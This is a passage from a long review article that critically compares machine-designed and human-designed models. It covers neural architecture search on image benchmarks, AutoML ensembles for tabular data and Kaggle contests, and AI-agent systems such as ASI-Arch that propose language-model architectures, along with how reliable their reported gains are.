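| ImageNet, phone-sized | ShuffleNet | about 5M, 0.52B steps | 70.9% correct | 5.3M, 0.56B steps | 74.0% correct |
| ImageNet, medium | Inception V3 | 23.8M, 5.7B steps | 78.8% correct | 22.6M, 4.9B steps | 80.8% correct |
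| ImageNet, large | DPN-131 | 79.5M, 32.0B steps | 81.5% correct | 88.9M, 23.8B steps | 82.7% correct |

NASNet-A clearly led on ImageNet, especially among networks small enough for a phone. One human design, SENet, matched its 82.7% accuracy but needed nearly twice the compute. On CIFAR-10 the two were about level, and which one did better depended on cutout, a training method that blanks out a random square of each picture.

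Cutout also shows how much of a network's accuracy can come from its training recipe. It reduced the error of the small NASNet-A from 3.41% to 2.65%, a drop several times the gap between that network and its human-designed rival. NASNet-A was also trained with a technique of its own, which switches off random paths through the cell increasingly often as training goes on. Zoph and colleagues report that this improved its accuracy significantly. The table therefore compares each architecture combined with its training recipe.

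### How much came from people

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) tried to separate these contributions in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*. To measure the effect of the training recipe, they trained eight random designs from the DARTS search space on CIFAR-10 in ten different ways. Accuracy differed by more than 3 percentage points between the plainest and most elaborate recipes. Without any search, the best of the eight designs reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the record at the time.

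To assess the quality of networks in the search space, researchers trained 214 random designs from it using the same procedure. Accuracy ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, with an average of 97.03%. Human designers had refined the space so well that it contained hardly any bad networks. The researchers then replaced its operations with a deliberately worse set and trained 56 random designs. Average accuracy fell by only 0.18 percentage points. They concluded that the hand-designed arrangement of the cells mattered more than the operations the program was searching for.

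Finally, they tested eight search methods on five image collections. If Acc_m is the average accuracy of eight searched designs and Acc_r that of eight random ones from the same space, trained in the same way, the improvement due to search is

$$RI=100\times\frac{Acc_m-Acc_r}{Acc_r}$$

The searched designs did worse than random ones in 13 of the 40 comparisons. The largest gain over random designs was 2.87% and the largest loss was 3.44%, both on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, where researchers had tuned most of these methods, no method gained more than 0.74%.

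These small differences also make it hard to explain why one design beats another. Yang and colleagues trained 32 random designs twice, changing only the random numbers used in training. Accuracy shifted by 0.13 points on average and by as much as 0.39, and agreement between the two rankings was only 0.48 on the scale from 0 to 1. The top design may therefore have beaten the next few by chance.

### The case for and against search

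Yang and colleagues compared designs found by search with the average random design. Lindauer and Hutter distinguish this baseline from random search, which tries many random designs and keeps the best. Random search is harder to beat, and the evidence on whether more sophisticated methods beat it is mixed.

Zoph and Le found that their controller beat random search on a language task. Zoph and colleagues repeated the comparison on images with NASNet's cells. The best network that reinforcement learning found was over 1% better on CIFAR-10 than the best from random search, and its top 5 and top 25 networks were also better on average. They noted that the gap was smaller than in the earlier work and took this as a sign that their search space was good.

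*Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2019) found a consistent advantage for search in NAS-Bench-101, an older lookup table of 423,624 networks trained on CIFAR-10. After trying 2,000 networks, random search averaged 93.66% accuracy on the test pictures and evolution 93.97%. Choosing the network with the highest validation score in the whole table averaged 94.18%, so random search's choices made about 9% more mistakes than networks chosen this way. Even checking every validation score usually missed the best network, which scores 94.32%, because validation scores vary from one training run to the next.

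Li and Talwalkar reported results that favour random search. When they saved computing time by stopping the training of weak candidates early, random search reached 2.85% error on CIFAR-10, compared with a published 2.89% for ENAS, though DARTS still did better. A version in which the random designs shared weights roughly matched DARTS. They also examined twelve papers that had introduced new search methods at leading conferences since 2018, and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

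The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the search spaces differ. NAS-Bench-101 includes many networks that train badly or score very poorly, so a method that learns to avoid them has an advantage. Examples are networks whose cells contain only pooling, an operation without weights that keeps the largest number in each patch. The DARTS space has hardly any such networks, so search adds less there than in a space that people have done less to narrow.

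Faster learning could also explain NASNet's lead of over 1%. Zoph and colleagues measured the lead after 20 epochs, long before the networks had finished training, so a design that learned faster could be ahead even if it would end up no more accurate. Researchers later found that popular search methods tend to pick designs that train quickly.

### Why searched cells are wide and shallow

By 2019, several search methods had produced cells that looked alike. *Are Neural Architecture Search Benchmarks Well Designed?* (2023) cites a finding that search spaces are highly redundant and that different methods arrive at similar patterns. Shu, Wang and Cai (2019), in *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*, asked what the shared pattern was and why it kept appearing.

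"Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search" maps the connections inside five well-known cells, including those of NASNet, AmoebaNet, ENAS and DARTS. It measures a cell's depth by the longest path through it and its width by the number of inner nodes that take input directly from outside the cell. The searched cells were close to the widest and shallowest that their search spaces allowed. Most inner nodes processed the cell's input in parallel instead of passing results along a chain.

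Shu and colleagues then rewired the cells at random, keeping the operations, and trained the variants alongside the originals. The wide, shallow originals learned fastest and most steadily. As the DARTS cell became narrower and deeper, it learned more slowly, and with a large step size one variant failed to learn. Changing the operations while keeping the wiring made almost no difference to how fast the cells learned.

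They explained this with a simplified cell whose operations only multiply their input by a matrix of weights. In the widest version each inner point works directly on the input x, so its output is $W^{(i)}x$. In the narrowest version the points form a chain, and the output is $W^{(i)}W^{(i-1)}\cdots W^{(1)}x$. Training adjusts weights by following the slope of the error, which is easier when the slope changes gradually. Let $L^{(i)}$ be the limit on how fast the slope for matrix i can change in the wide cell, and $\lambda^{(j)}$ the largest eigenvalue of matrix j, a measure of how much it stretches its input. The limit in the narrow cell is then

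$$\left(\prod_{j=1}^{i-1}\lambda^{(j)}\right)L^{(i)}$$

If the first three matrices each have a largest eigenvalue of 2, the chain's limit for the fourth is eight times as high. A similar result holds for the random noise in the slope. These upper limits apply to a simplified cell, but plots of the trained networks showed the same tendency.

Most searches score candidates before they have finished training, which favors networks that learn quickly. Wide, shallow cells train quickly, which explains why the programs picked them, but the extra width had no consistent effect on final accuracy. When Shu and colleagues trained the networks to the end, some randomly rewired variants beat the originals for every method except AmoebaNet. When they rewired all five cells to be as wide and shallow as possible, error fell for all five on CIFAR-100, but rose for four of the five on CIFAR-10 and for all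 five on a reduced version of ImageNet.

DARTS failed more badly in Dong and Yang's small space. It settled on cells in which every connection copied its input, and those networks classified only 54.3% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, while random search reached 93.7%. Dong and Yang suspected that DARTS's settings suited a different search space. Sinha and Chen attribute such failures in methods like DARTS to operations that have no weights, which let the error fall quickly at first. As with Thompson's early circuits that just wired input to output, the program found what the score rewarded, and the score would have had to change for it to find a better design.

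This is one of the more successful analyses of machine-made designs. The researchers found a recurring pattern, traced it to the way the programs scored candidates, and gave a partly mathematical explanation of its effect. They also showed that width is not what makes networks accurate. Because every good search method produced wide cells, someone might otherwise have concluded that it was and taught other designers a false rule.

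### The human replies

In *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition* (2019), Saining Xie and colleagues at Facebook used standard random-graph generators to decide which parts of a network to connect. Shu and colleagues note that the resulting networks were competitive with expert designs. People still chose the operations and the overall layout, so the result is further evidence that a good framework can make up for arbitrary wiring.

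Ilija Radosavovic and colleagues, also at Facebook, used random sampling to learn rules of design. In *Designing Network Design Spaces* (2020), they trained large samples of random networks, looked for features that the better ones shared, narrowed the design space accordingly and sampled again. They arrived at RegNet, a family of networks whose layers widen roughly linearly with depth. They reported that, with comparable training and compute, RegNets were more accurate than the popular EfficientNets, whose basic design had come from a search, and up to five times faster on GPUs. People can use the rule about widths to design networks of any size, rather than copying a single winning architecture. However, the rule comes from measurement, without a full explanation of why it holds.

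In *ResNet strikes back* (2021), Ross Wightman, Hugo Touvron and Hervé Jégou trained the unchanged 50-layer ResNet with newer methods. It reached 80.4% accuracy on ImageNet, close to the 80.8% that a NASNet-A of similar size had achieved in 2017. Better training alone could therefore recover most of an apparent two-year advance in architecture. This doesn't show that the two architectures are equal, because NASNet-A might also improve with the newer methods.

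*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Zhuang Liu and colleagues, 2022) separated the effects of the training recipe and the architecture more carefully. A modern recipe raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 78.8%. The researchers then changed the architecture one step at a time, borrowing many ideas from transformers (the type of network behind current language models), and recorded the accuracy after each step. The final network, ConvNeXt, reached 82.0% with about the same compute. Readers can follow each step from the old design to the new one, which they can't do with a search that tests thousands of candidates. They still can't be sure why each step helped, or whether it would have helped in a different order.

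### Searched architectures in language models

Developers later applied architecture search to language models, mainly to make existing designs run more efficiently. Each layer of a transformer contains an attention part, which combines information from different words in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word's data separately. Attention needs more memory as the text gets longer because the model has to keep data on every earlier word.

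In *Puzzle* (2024), Akhiad Bercovich and colleagues at Nvidia start from a finished model and prepare substitutes for the parts of each layer. The substitutes need less memory or computation, such as a smaller feed-forward part or an attention part that stores less data. A part can also be removed entirely. The researchers train each substitute separately to imitate the part it replaces, and measure how much worse the model performs after each change alone. A standard optimisation program then picks the combination with the best total score that fits given limits on memory and speed. Finally, they train the assembled model as a whole to correct mismatches between its parts.

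Nvidia applied Puzzle to a 70-billion-weight Llama model from Meta. The result had 51 billion weights, kept 98.4% of the original's accuracy on benchmarks, and produced text at 2.17 times the rate. In 2025 Nvidia released more models made with Puzzle in its Llama-Nemotron series, including one with 253 billion weights derived from Meta's 405-billion-weight model. This comparison differs from the one on ImageNet because the new model starts from the human design and inherits most of its knowledge from it. Search made the human design faster but slightly less accurate, and nobody trained the resulting architecture from scratch to see how it would perform on its own.

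Developers can also use the scores for single substitutions to see which parts a model can do without. But adding the scores up assumes that the effects of several changes are roughly independent. That assumption failed in Thompson's circuit, where changes to several cells seemed harmless individually but mattered in combination. Puzzle's developers can test the assembled model to see whether the combination works, even if their scores don't fully explain the result.

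Yuxian Gu and colleagues at Nvidia relied more on human design in *Jet-Nemotron* (2025). They also began with a trained model, froze its feed-forward weights and searched only the attention parts. A program learned which layers needed full attention and which could use a form that takes less computation and keeps a fixed amount of data however long the text is. The researchers compared existing versions of this simpler form, designed a new one themselves, and searched again for settings that ran fast on real chips. Their 2-billion-weight model matched or beat several well-known models of similar size on a range of benchmarks, and generated text up to 53.6 times as fast when the text was very long, which is when full attention takes the most computation.

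The search also showed that only a few of the original model's attention layers mattered much for a given ability, and that the layers important for finding a fact in a long text sometimes differed from those important for answering exam questions. Spacing the full-attention layers evenly, as human designers often do, gave worse results than putting them where they had proved useful in the search. The team also found that speed on long texts depended more on how much data the attention layers stored than on how many weights the model had, so they held that storage fixed while they varied the other settings. Other designers can reuse these findings without adopting the searched model. However, AI agents that write new architectures as code now work in far wider spaces, where a comparable analysis is harder.

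## AutoML on tables of data, compared with human data scientists

Neural architecture search is one branch of AutoML (automated machine learning), software that chooses a model, its settings or its architecture in place of a human designer. Much of AutoML deals with tables rather than pictures. A bank's table might have a row for each customer and a column for each fact about them. The task is to predict one column, such as whether the customer will leave, from the others. AutoML tools usually do this with an ensemble, a weighted combination of many models, rather than the single best model.

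AutoGluon, an open-source tool from Amazon, follows a procedure that people designed. In *AutoGluon-Tabular* (2020), Erickson, Mueller and colleagues describe many of its methods as tricks that data scientists already knew from contests. According to *AMLB* (2022), a comparison of AutoML tools, AutoGluon trains a predetermined set of models and doesn't tune their settings. But nobody designs the ensemble it builds for a given table, and that ensemble is very hard to interpret.

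### How stacking and weighting work

Suppose the task is to predict house prices, in thousands of euros, and the tool uses only two kinds of model. One is a set of decision trees, and the other averages the prices of the most similar houses.

1. The program splits the rows into three parts. It trains three copies of each model, each on two of the parts, and uses each copy to predict the part it did not see. Every house now has predictions from models that never saw its real price.
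2. The program adds these predictions to the table as new columns and trains a second layer of models, P and Q, on the wider table. This is called stacking. If the first-layer models had seen the real prices, P and Q would come to rely on whichever one had memorised them.
3. The program sets the weights. It starts with the better of P and Q, then keeps adding whichever model most reduces the error of the average. It may add the same model more than once.

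| | House 1 | House 2 | House 3 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real price | 200 | 300 | 400 | |
| P | 210 | 290 | 420 | 13.3 |
| Q | 180 | 310 | 370 | 20.0 |
| P and Q once each | 195 | 300 | 395 | 3.3 |
| P twice, Q once | 200 | 296.7 | 403.3 | 2.2 |

A fourth addition of either model would raise the error, so the program stops after three and predicts ⅔P + ⅓Q. The mixture beats both models because they err in opposite directions.

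Suppose the tree model prices a new house at 220 and the similarity model prices it at 260. P follows the tree model for small plots and the similarity model for large ones, while Q always averages the two. For a small plot, P gives 220 and Q gives 240, so the ensemble predicts 226.7. For a slightly larger plot, P switches to 260 and the prediction jumps to 253.3, even if both first-layer predictions stay the same. Reading both first-layer models would not explain the jump. The 2020 version of AutoGluon used six kinds of model. Two layers with eight copies of each kind would make 96 trained models, and one of them may contain hundreds of trees.

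Erickson, Mueller and colleagues removed parts of the recipe one after another and ran each version on 39 tables. They rescaled the errors so that the best version on each table scored 0 and the worst scored 1. The average rescaled error rose from 0.17 to 0.22 when they stopped repeating the split with new random divisions of the data, and to 0.52 when they also removed the second layer. These tests show which steps in the recipe matter, but they don't explain why a particular customer gets a particular prediction.

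### AutoGluon in Kaggle contests

On the website Kaggle, companies publish one table of data with the answers and another without them. Teams of data scientists predict the missing answers, and Kaggle ranks the teams. Erickson, Mueller and colleagues entered AutoGluon in 11 of these contests, nearly all of which had already ended. For each contest, they gave it the raw data and four hours to train.

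"AutoGluon-Tabular: Robust and Accurate AutoML for Structured Data" emphasises two contests in which AutoGluon beat about 99% of the teams. It would have come 42nd of 3,505 in one about classifying products and 39th of 2,920 in one about insurance claims. Over all 11 contests, though, it beat a median of 46.2% of teams, and in six it did worse than most teams. Its results ranged from beating 98.8% of teams to beating 16.9%, in a contest run by Mercedes-Benz where a rival tool from Google beat 65.8%.

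The rankings are also unstable. In a contest on bank customers' satisfaction, AutoGluon beat 82.3% of teams after four hours of training but 39.9% after eight, probably because many teams had almost the same score. The choice of contests favoured automation. The researchers included four in which Google's tool had already done well, and listed 15 others they judged unsuitable for AutoML. Some of those had data in several files that a person must first join, some had patterns that changed over time, and two about New York taxi trips needed geographical knowledge.

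### The columns that experts add

Tschalzev, Marton and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Perspective on Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Tabular Data*, object that such comparisons do not examine the winning human methods. They rebuilt expert solutions for ten Kaggle contests and separated the experts' models from their feature engineering, which means making new columns from existing ones, such as the average purchase in each customer's region. In one contest about bank transactions, the expert solution turned 200 columns into 600.

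They then trained seven kinds of model with and without these columns. Adding the columns changed the models' ranking considerably and narrowed the gaps between the best ones, so the choice of columns can matter more than the choice of model. Newer models had automated some of the experts' work, but all of them still gained from the added columns. In every contest, at least one of the models reached the top 1% of participants.

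In six of the ten contests, the experts had also used the test table, which contains everything except the answers. For instance, they counted how often each value occurred in the training and test tables combined. A bank that assesses one loan application at a time has no such table of future applicants. Tschalzev and colleagues point out that some real applications do allow this use of test data, but it makes a contest ranking a poor guide to applications that don't.

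### The position in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now compare methods for tables mainly on a benchmark that Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TabArena*. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier research and kept only 51. They tested most models in three ways: with default settings, with the best of about 200 settings, and with a weighted combination of those settings. They rated the results on the Elo scale, which also ranks chess players. If one method's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is

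$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

and a random forest (a large set of decision trees) with default settings has a rating of 1000.

| Model | Default | Tuned | Tuned and combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1246 | 1349 | 1569 |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 1206 | 1450 | 1532 |
| CatBoost (decision trees) | 1432 | 1475 | 1489 |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | 1202 | 1236 | 1292 |
| Linear model | 856 | 882 | 919 |

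By the formula, the best combination would beat CatBoost, the best tuned model, about 63% of the time. A simulated ensemble of all the model types did even better and also beat AutoGluon. The weights in that ensemble don't reliably show which models are good, because the highest-rated models did not always get the largest weights.

Large pretrained networks have since overtaken stacked ensembles. Developers train such a network once, on millions of artificial tables or more, and it can then use the labelled rows of a new table to predict the missing labels without further training. *TabFM* (2026) reports that one such network won 72.1% of its comparisons with AutoGluon 1.5, and *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) claims a lead of 130 Elo points over AutoGluon 1.6. AutoGluon's developers now include pretrained networks in their own ensembles. One network can replace dozens of models, but TabFM has 400 million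 weights and is no easier to understand.

These networks ignore column names, so they can't use what people know about the subject. In *TabFM-Auto*, Fu, Su and colleagues (2026) had AI agents supply that knowledge. An agent reads the column names and the task description, writes code that adds or cleans columns, and keeps the changes that reduce the error, while TabFM's weights stay fixed. The best agent raised TabFM's rating from 1785 to 2013.

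One of the tables holds measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. From the column names, an agent worked out the Strouhal number, a standard quantity in the study of airflow, by multiplying frequency by thickness and dividing by air speed. Adding this and similar columns reduced the error by 17%. An acoustics engineer can read those few lines of code and judge whether the formula is appropriate, though nobody can read the network that uses it. The overall rating may be slightly too high, because the agents worked with the training rows of one split, and those rows served as test rows in other splits. Fu and colleagues also report ratings for the first split alone.

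AI agents have also attempted whole contests. OpenAI's benchmark MLE-bench contains 75 Kaggle contests, some on tables and others on pictures, text or sound. According to *MLEvolve* (2026), an experienced engineer would need under two hours for 22 of them and more than ten hours for 15. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports that its system, given 48 hours, would have won a medal in 57 of the 75 contests, including 19 golds. Under the thresholds listed in *MLE-World* (2026), a contest with 3,505 teams has only 17 gold places, so AutoGluon's 42nd place would have missed gold.

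But the agents and the human teams were not scored on the same test rows. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) explains that the benchmark takes new ones from each contest's training data. The teams also competed years ago with older software, and language models may have been trained on the winners' published solutions. Medal counts are noisy as well. In *MLE-World*'s experiments, one agent won twice as many golds as another but ranked about ten percentile points lower on average.

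Automation has therefore advanced well beyond the 2020 results. Domain knowledge still improves predictions, but people no longer have to turn it into columns themselves.

### Whether a readable model would do as well

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that people often don't need an unreadable model. When a table's columns are meaningful and well prepared, she wrote, simple and complex models often perform about equally. She reasoned that a table usually allows many models of nearly the same accuracy, and at least one is likely to be simple. Her example was a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences that predicts re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in US courts.

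The *TabArena* results count against this as a general rule. The Explainable Boosting Machine fits a curve for each column, showing how that column raises or lowers the prediction, and adds up the curves and some effects of pairs of columns. Its best version would beat the best version of RealMLP only about 17% of the time, and a linear model would beat RealMLP about 2% of the time.

Elo ratings count wins and ignore their size, so they can make a small but consistent difference look large. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues also compared errors, and found that the best method on each table had an error on average 14.4% lower than the Explainable Boosting Machine's and 6.4% lower than RealMLP's. That gap is real, but a user may accept it on some tables. The benchmark also used no feature engineering, so it didn't test the well-prepared columns that Rudin had in mind. Tschalzev and colleagues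 found that such columns narrow the gaps between models, which fits her argument, but they compared only complex models. A user can check how much the choice matters for a particular table by training both an interpretable model and a complex one.

### Trust and the detection of errors

Dakuo Wang and colleagues interviewed 20 data scientists at a large technology company for *Human-AI Collaboration in Data Science* (2019). Most expected to work alongside AutoML rather than lose their jobs to it. For *Whither AutoML?* (2021), Doris Xin and colleagues interviewed AutoML users, from hobbyists to industry researchers, and concluded that developers should aim for a partnership between user and tool instead of full automation. Users who work with AutoML in this way have to decide when to accept a model.

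Jaimie Drozdal and colleagues studied that decision in *Trust in AutoML* (2020) through interviews, an experiment and a task in which data scientists ranked kinds of information. They defined trust as willingness to put a model to use. Showing more about how the tool had produced a model increased trust, and the data scientists ranked performance scores and charts as the most important information. Relying on these is reasonable, but a flaw in the data that inflates the score will also increase trust in the model.

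*XAutoML* (2022) presents a tool that displays the models an AutoML system tried and explains their predictions. Its developers first asked 36 data scientists, subject experts and AutoML researchers what they wanted to see. Users who later tested the tool reported better understanding and more trust. These reports don't measure whether people reject faulty models more often with the tool.

Experiments that did look at errors are less encouraging. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues gave data scientists explanation tools and data with planted faults. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what their charts showed. One tool displayed a readable model of the same type as the Explainable Boosting Machine.

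In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Some participants saw how the model calculated its prices, and others saw only the result. Those who saw a simple calculation were better at predicting the model's output. But participants who saw how the model worked were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake on an unusual apartment, apparently because they had too much to look at.

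### Checks that do not require reading the ensemble

The most common check, as with image networks, is to measure the error on held-back data. This shows how well the ensemble predicts cases like those in the table, but not how well it will predict when conditions change. A random split can hide this problem by mixing old and new rows. After applying their other criteria, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues found 51 datasets for which a random split was appropriate and 68 for which it wasn't. For data collected over time, a user can train on earlier rows and test on later ones, though this only reveals changes that have already happened.

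Users can also look for leakage, meaning information in the table that would not be available when the model has to predict. An "account closing fee" column would perfectly predict which customers leave, because the bank fills it in after they leave. The held-back rows contain the same column, so the model's score on them looks excellent. A user can train a model on each column separately and investigate any column that predicts suspiciously well. This misses leaks spread over several columns, and the user still has to know when and how each value was recorded.

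A third option is to train a simple, readable model on the same table. If it is about as accurate, the user may not need the ensemble, and if the two disagree strongly about certain rows, those rows are worth checking. The readable model can also expose mistakes that held-back data would appear to support. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes one. Models trained on hospital records had found that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the records because hospitals gave those patients intensive care straight away, but a hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have put them in danger. Doctors could see the error in a readable model and remove it, because they knew how hospitals treat patients with asthma. However, a simple model may not reveal a similar error that the ensemble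 has learned from a combination of many columns.

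## Language-model architectures designed by AI agents

The searches that found NASNet and its relatives could only choose from options that people had listed. An AI agent, meaning a language model that can run programs and act on the results, can write a network's code and so propose almost any architecture it can program. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a system called ASI-Arch that did this in 1,773 trials and produced 105 designs that they call state of the art. A 2026 revision of the paper adds repeat runs with newer language models.

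ASI-Arch looks for replacements for a transformer's attention. Ordinary attention compares every word with all earlier ones, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. In linear attention, which has a memory of fixed size, the work grows only in proportion to the length. The agents started from DeltaNet, a human design of this kind. DeltaNet's memory is a grid of numbers S that stores values v under keys k. To store a new value, the network looks up what the memory already holds under that key and writes in a correction:

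$$S_{\text{new}}=S+\beta\,(v-Sk)\,k^{\top}$$

β sets the strength of the correction. If β is 1 and the key k has length 1, looking up k afterwards returns exactly v.

### The research loop

ASI-Arch divides the work among three kinds of agent, all built on commercial language models. The researcher agent takes one of the ten best designs so far as a parent and sees four lower-ranked ones as examples. It also receives three entries, chosen to match weaknesses in earlier results, from a library that the team distilled from about 100 papers on linear attention. It writes the new code and the reason for the change in a single step. Checks reject proposals whose reasons repeat earlier ones or whose code has faults.

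The engineer agent trains the network. If the code crashes, a debugging agent gets the error message and tries again. The analyser agent compares the result with those of the parent and sibling designs, and writes down lessons for later rounds.

Xu and colleagues contrast this with older searches, whose designers fixed the search space in advance. People still set limits here, because the instructions require every design to keep DeltaNet's inputs, outputs and main dimensions, and to avoid computation that grows with the square of the text's length. The search space is very wide, but it is based on DeltaNet, which people designed.

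Each candidate's score, or fitness, has three equal parts:

$$\text{Fitness}=\tfrac{1}{3}\left[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}})+\sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}})+J\right]$$

The first two terms measure improvement over DeltaNet in training error and on test questions. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. To calculate J, another language model judges novelty, efficiency, complexity and elegance and gives a mark s from 1 to 10, which is rescaled to (s − 1)/9. If a candidate gets 0.8 for training error, 0.7 for the test questions and a mark of 7, J is 0.67 and the fitness is 0.72.

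Because the curve flattens, even large gains hardly raise the first two terms, so the judge's marks had more influence on the ranking after about 900 trials. Xu and colleagues intended this, and they cite the steady rise in the marks as evidence that the search kept exploring more refined designs. But a search improves whatever its score rewards, so the designs may have come to suit the judge better without becoming more refined.

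### From 1,773 trials to five large models

The first stage used networks of 20 million weights, trained on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and tested on 500 questions per benchmark. Of the 1,773 candidates, 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the other filters. The team rebuilt about 150 of them with 340 million weights. At that size, 105 beat both DeltaNet and its human-designed successor Gated DeltaNet, which can also gradually weaken older stored information. The team then trained five of the 105 with 1.3 billion weights on 15 billion tokens.

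Performance at the smallest size, 20 million weights, poorly predicted performance at the next, 340 million. The selected design with the best test score at 20 million beat Gated DeltaNet by 4.09 points at that size but by only 1.28 points at 340 million. The best design at 340 million had beaten Gated DeltaNet by 0.43 points at 20 million, and it was not among the five finalists. The team also considered training error and the language model's judgment when ranking the designs.

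The number of successful designs grew almost linearly with the number of trials, and Xu and colleagues conclude that more computing power reliably brings more discoveries. Growth would also be linear if every trial had the same chance of meeting a fixed standard, so it doesn't show that the agents were getting better at design. In one of two later reruns, each with 120 results, the best score did not improve between the 20th result and the 100th.

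### Parallel paths and learned gates

The five finalists share a pattern. Each layer sends its input along several parallel paths, such as a plain copy, a convolution over the last few words, another over a longer stretch, and DeltaNet's memory. A gate then decides how much of each path's result to use. If P_i(x) is the result of path i for input x, the layer's output is roughly

$$y=\sum_i g_i(x)\,P_i(x)$$

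During training, the network learns to compute the gate values g_i from the input, so it can use nearby words at some points in the text and older information at others.

The finalists differ mostly in their gates. Some gates divide a total of 1 among the paths, so three paths with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 would get shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. FusionGatedFIRNet, which had the highest average score, gives each path an independent value between 0 and 1, so several paths can stay open together. The same raw scores would become 0.88, 0.73 and 0.5. HierGateNet divides the total first between local and distant information, then again within each group. It also sets a minimum share for important paths so that training cannot shut them off.

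An engineer can follow these designs on paper, but the shared pattern does not prove that gates make them good. Wide, shallow cells recurred in image networks because they learned quickly, but they had no consistent effect on final accuracy. Gates might have a similar advantage in ASI-Arch's first stage, which lasted only 2,000 training steps. The scoring may also have favoured them directly, since the team told the judge to treat DeltaNet as a 5 and Gated DeltaNet as a 10.

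### The comparison with human designs

Xu and colleagues compared the finalists with three human designs. The figures are average percentages of correct answers. The agents had used the first eight tests during the search, but not the other six.

| Design | Eight search tests | Six new tests | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet (human) | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet (human) | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 |
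| Mamba2 (human) | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |
| HierGateNet | 56.59 | 45.40 | 51.79 |
| ContentSharpRouter | 56.44 | 45.19 | 51.61 |
| PathGateFusionNet | 56.62 | 44.63 | 51.48 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | 55.74 | 44.93 | 51.11 |

The claim of nearly three times the gain compares the best design's 0.97-point lead over DeltaNet with Mamba2's 0.34-point lead. The ratio changes easily because both leads depend on DeltaNet's single score. If that score were 0.2 points higher, the ratio would be 5.5, and if it were 0.2 lower, about 2.2. The best design leads Mamba2 by 0.63 points, but it was the best of five candidates, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck.

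The five finalists beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the tests used in the search but by only 0.29 on new tests. Xu and colleagues take the 0.29-point lead as confirmation that the agents did not merely fit the search tests. That lead does suggest that some of the gain carries over, though one finalist, PathGateFusionNet, did slightly worse than DeltaNet on the new tests.

Each model has one score per test, with no range to show how much it might change if someone trained the network again. Some of the tests are small. All the scores on one reading test, QA4MRE, are multiples of 1/120, which implies 120 questions. If p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions, the standard error from the choice of questions is

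$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.4\times0.6}{120}}\approx0.045$$

or about 4.5 points. Gated DeltaNet trails DeltaNet on this test by 5 points, which is six questions, and on a yes-or-no test called BoolQ by 6.6. Without those two tests, it would lead DeltaNet by about 0.29 points on average instead of trailing by 0.58. The order of the human designs therefore depends on two of the 14 tests.

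A smaller project shows how far a single run can mislead. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) presents AgentNAS, in which a language model designs a network and a conventional search then varies its parts. On a task with images projected onto a sphere, the published run cut the error from 45.08% to 38.71%. Over ten runs with different random numbers, the average error fell only from 47.42% to 45.21%. Each of these runs repeated the whole search, so their results vary more than they would from retraining one finished network, but they still show why Xu and colleagues' comparison needs repeated runs.

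The best evidence for ASI-Arch's designs is their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word in a text. Every word contributes to it, so it is usually less noisy than a count of correct answers. On Wikipedia text, all five finalists had lower perplexity than all three human designs. FusionGatedFIRNet reached 15.77, compared with 16.66 for Mamba2 and 17.00 for DeltaNet. These figures also come from only one training run per model, but they make it more likely that at least the best design is a real improvement.

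The finalists improved on DeltaNet but needed 42% to 99% more memory, trained 18% to 32% more slowly, and processed input text at little more than half its speed. Xu and colleagues consider this competitive because several finalists processed input text about as fast as Mamba2. But every model trained on the same amount of text, so the finalists used more computing time than DeltaNet. A larger DeltaNet given the same computing time might have come closer to their results.

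The revised paper also compares ASI-Arch with OpenEvolve, a general-purpose program in the style of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. Each made 120 attempts using the same language model, and 37.4% of ASI-Arch's attempts produced a usable design, compared with 8.3% of OpenEvolve's. ASI-Arch's best results were also better, perhaps partly because it had about 45 usable designs to choose from, while OpenEvolve had ten. Asking the same language model for 1,773 designs without showing it any results would be a closer equivalent of the random baseline in image research.

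### Carrying the rules to other families

ASI-Arch also condensed the 105 designs into general rules about routing, gating and stability, and applied these rules to three other network families. In models with 340 million weights, the average score rose by 0.35 points for Mamba2, 0.14 for HGRN2 and 2.05 for GLA. The team attributes GLA's larger gain to its resemblance to DeltaNet.

Reusing a design rule in other architectures is a good test of it, because a trick that depended on a quirk of DeltaNet would probably fail elsewhere. The evidence is weak for Mamba2 and HGRN2, where the gains are small and the team reports only the variant it selected. GLA's gain is more convincing, but GLA started well behind the other two, and even with the new rules it scored 47.60, just below the unmodified HGRN2 and Mamba2. The rules may have given GLA something that the better designs already had.

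### Guards against false gains

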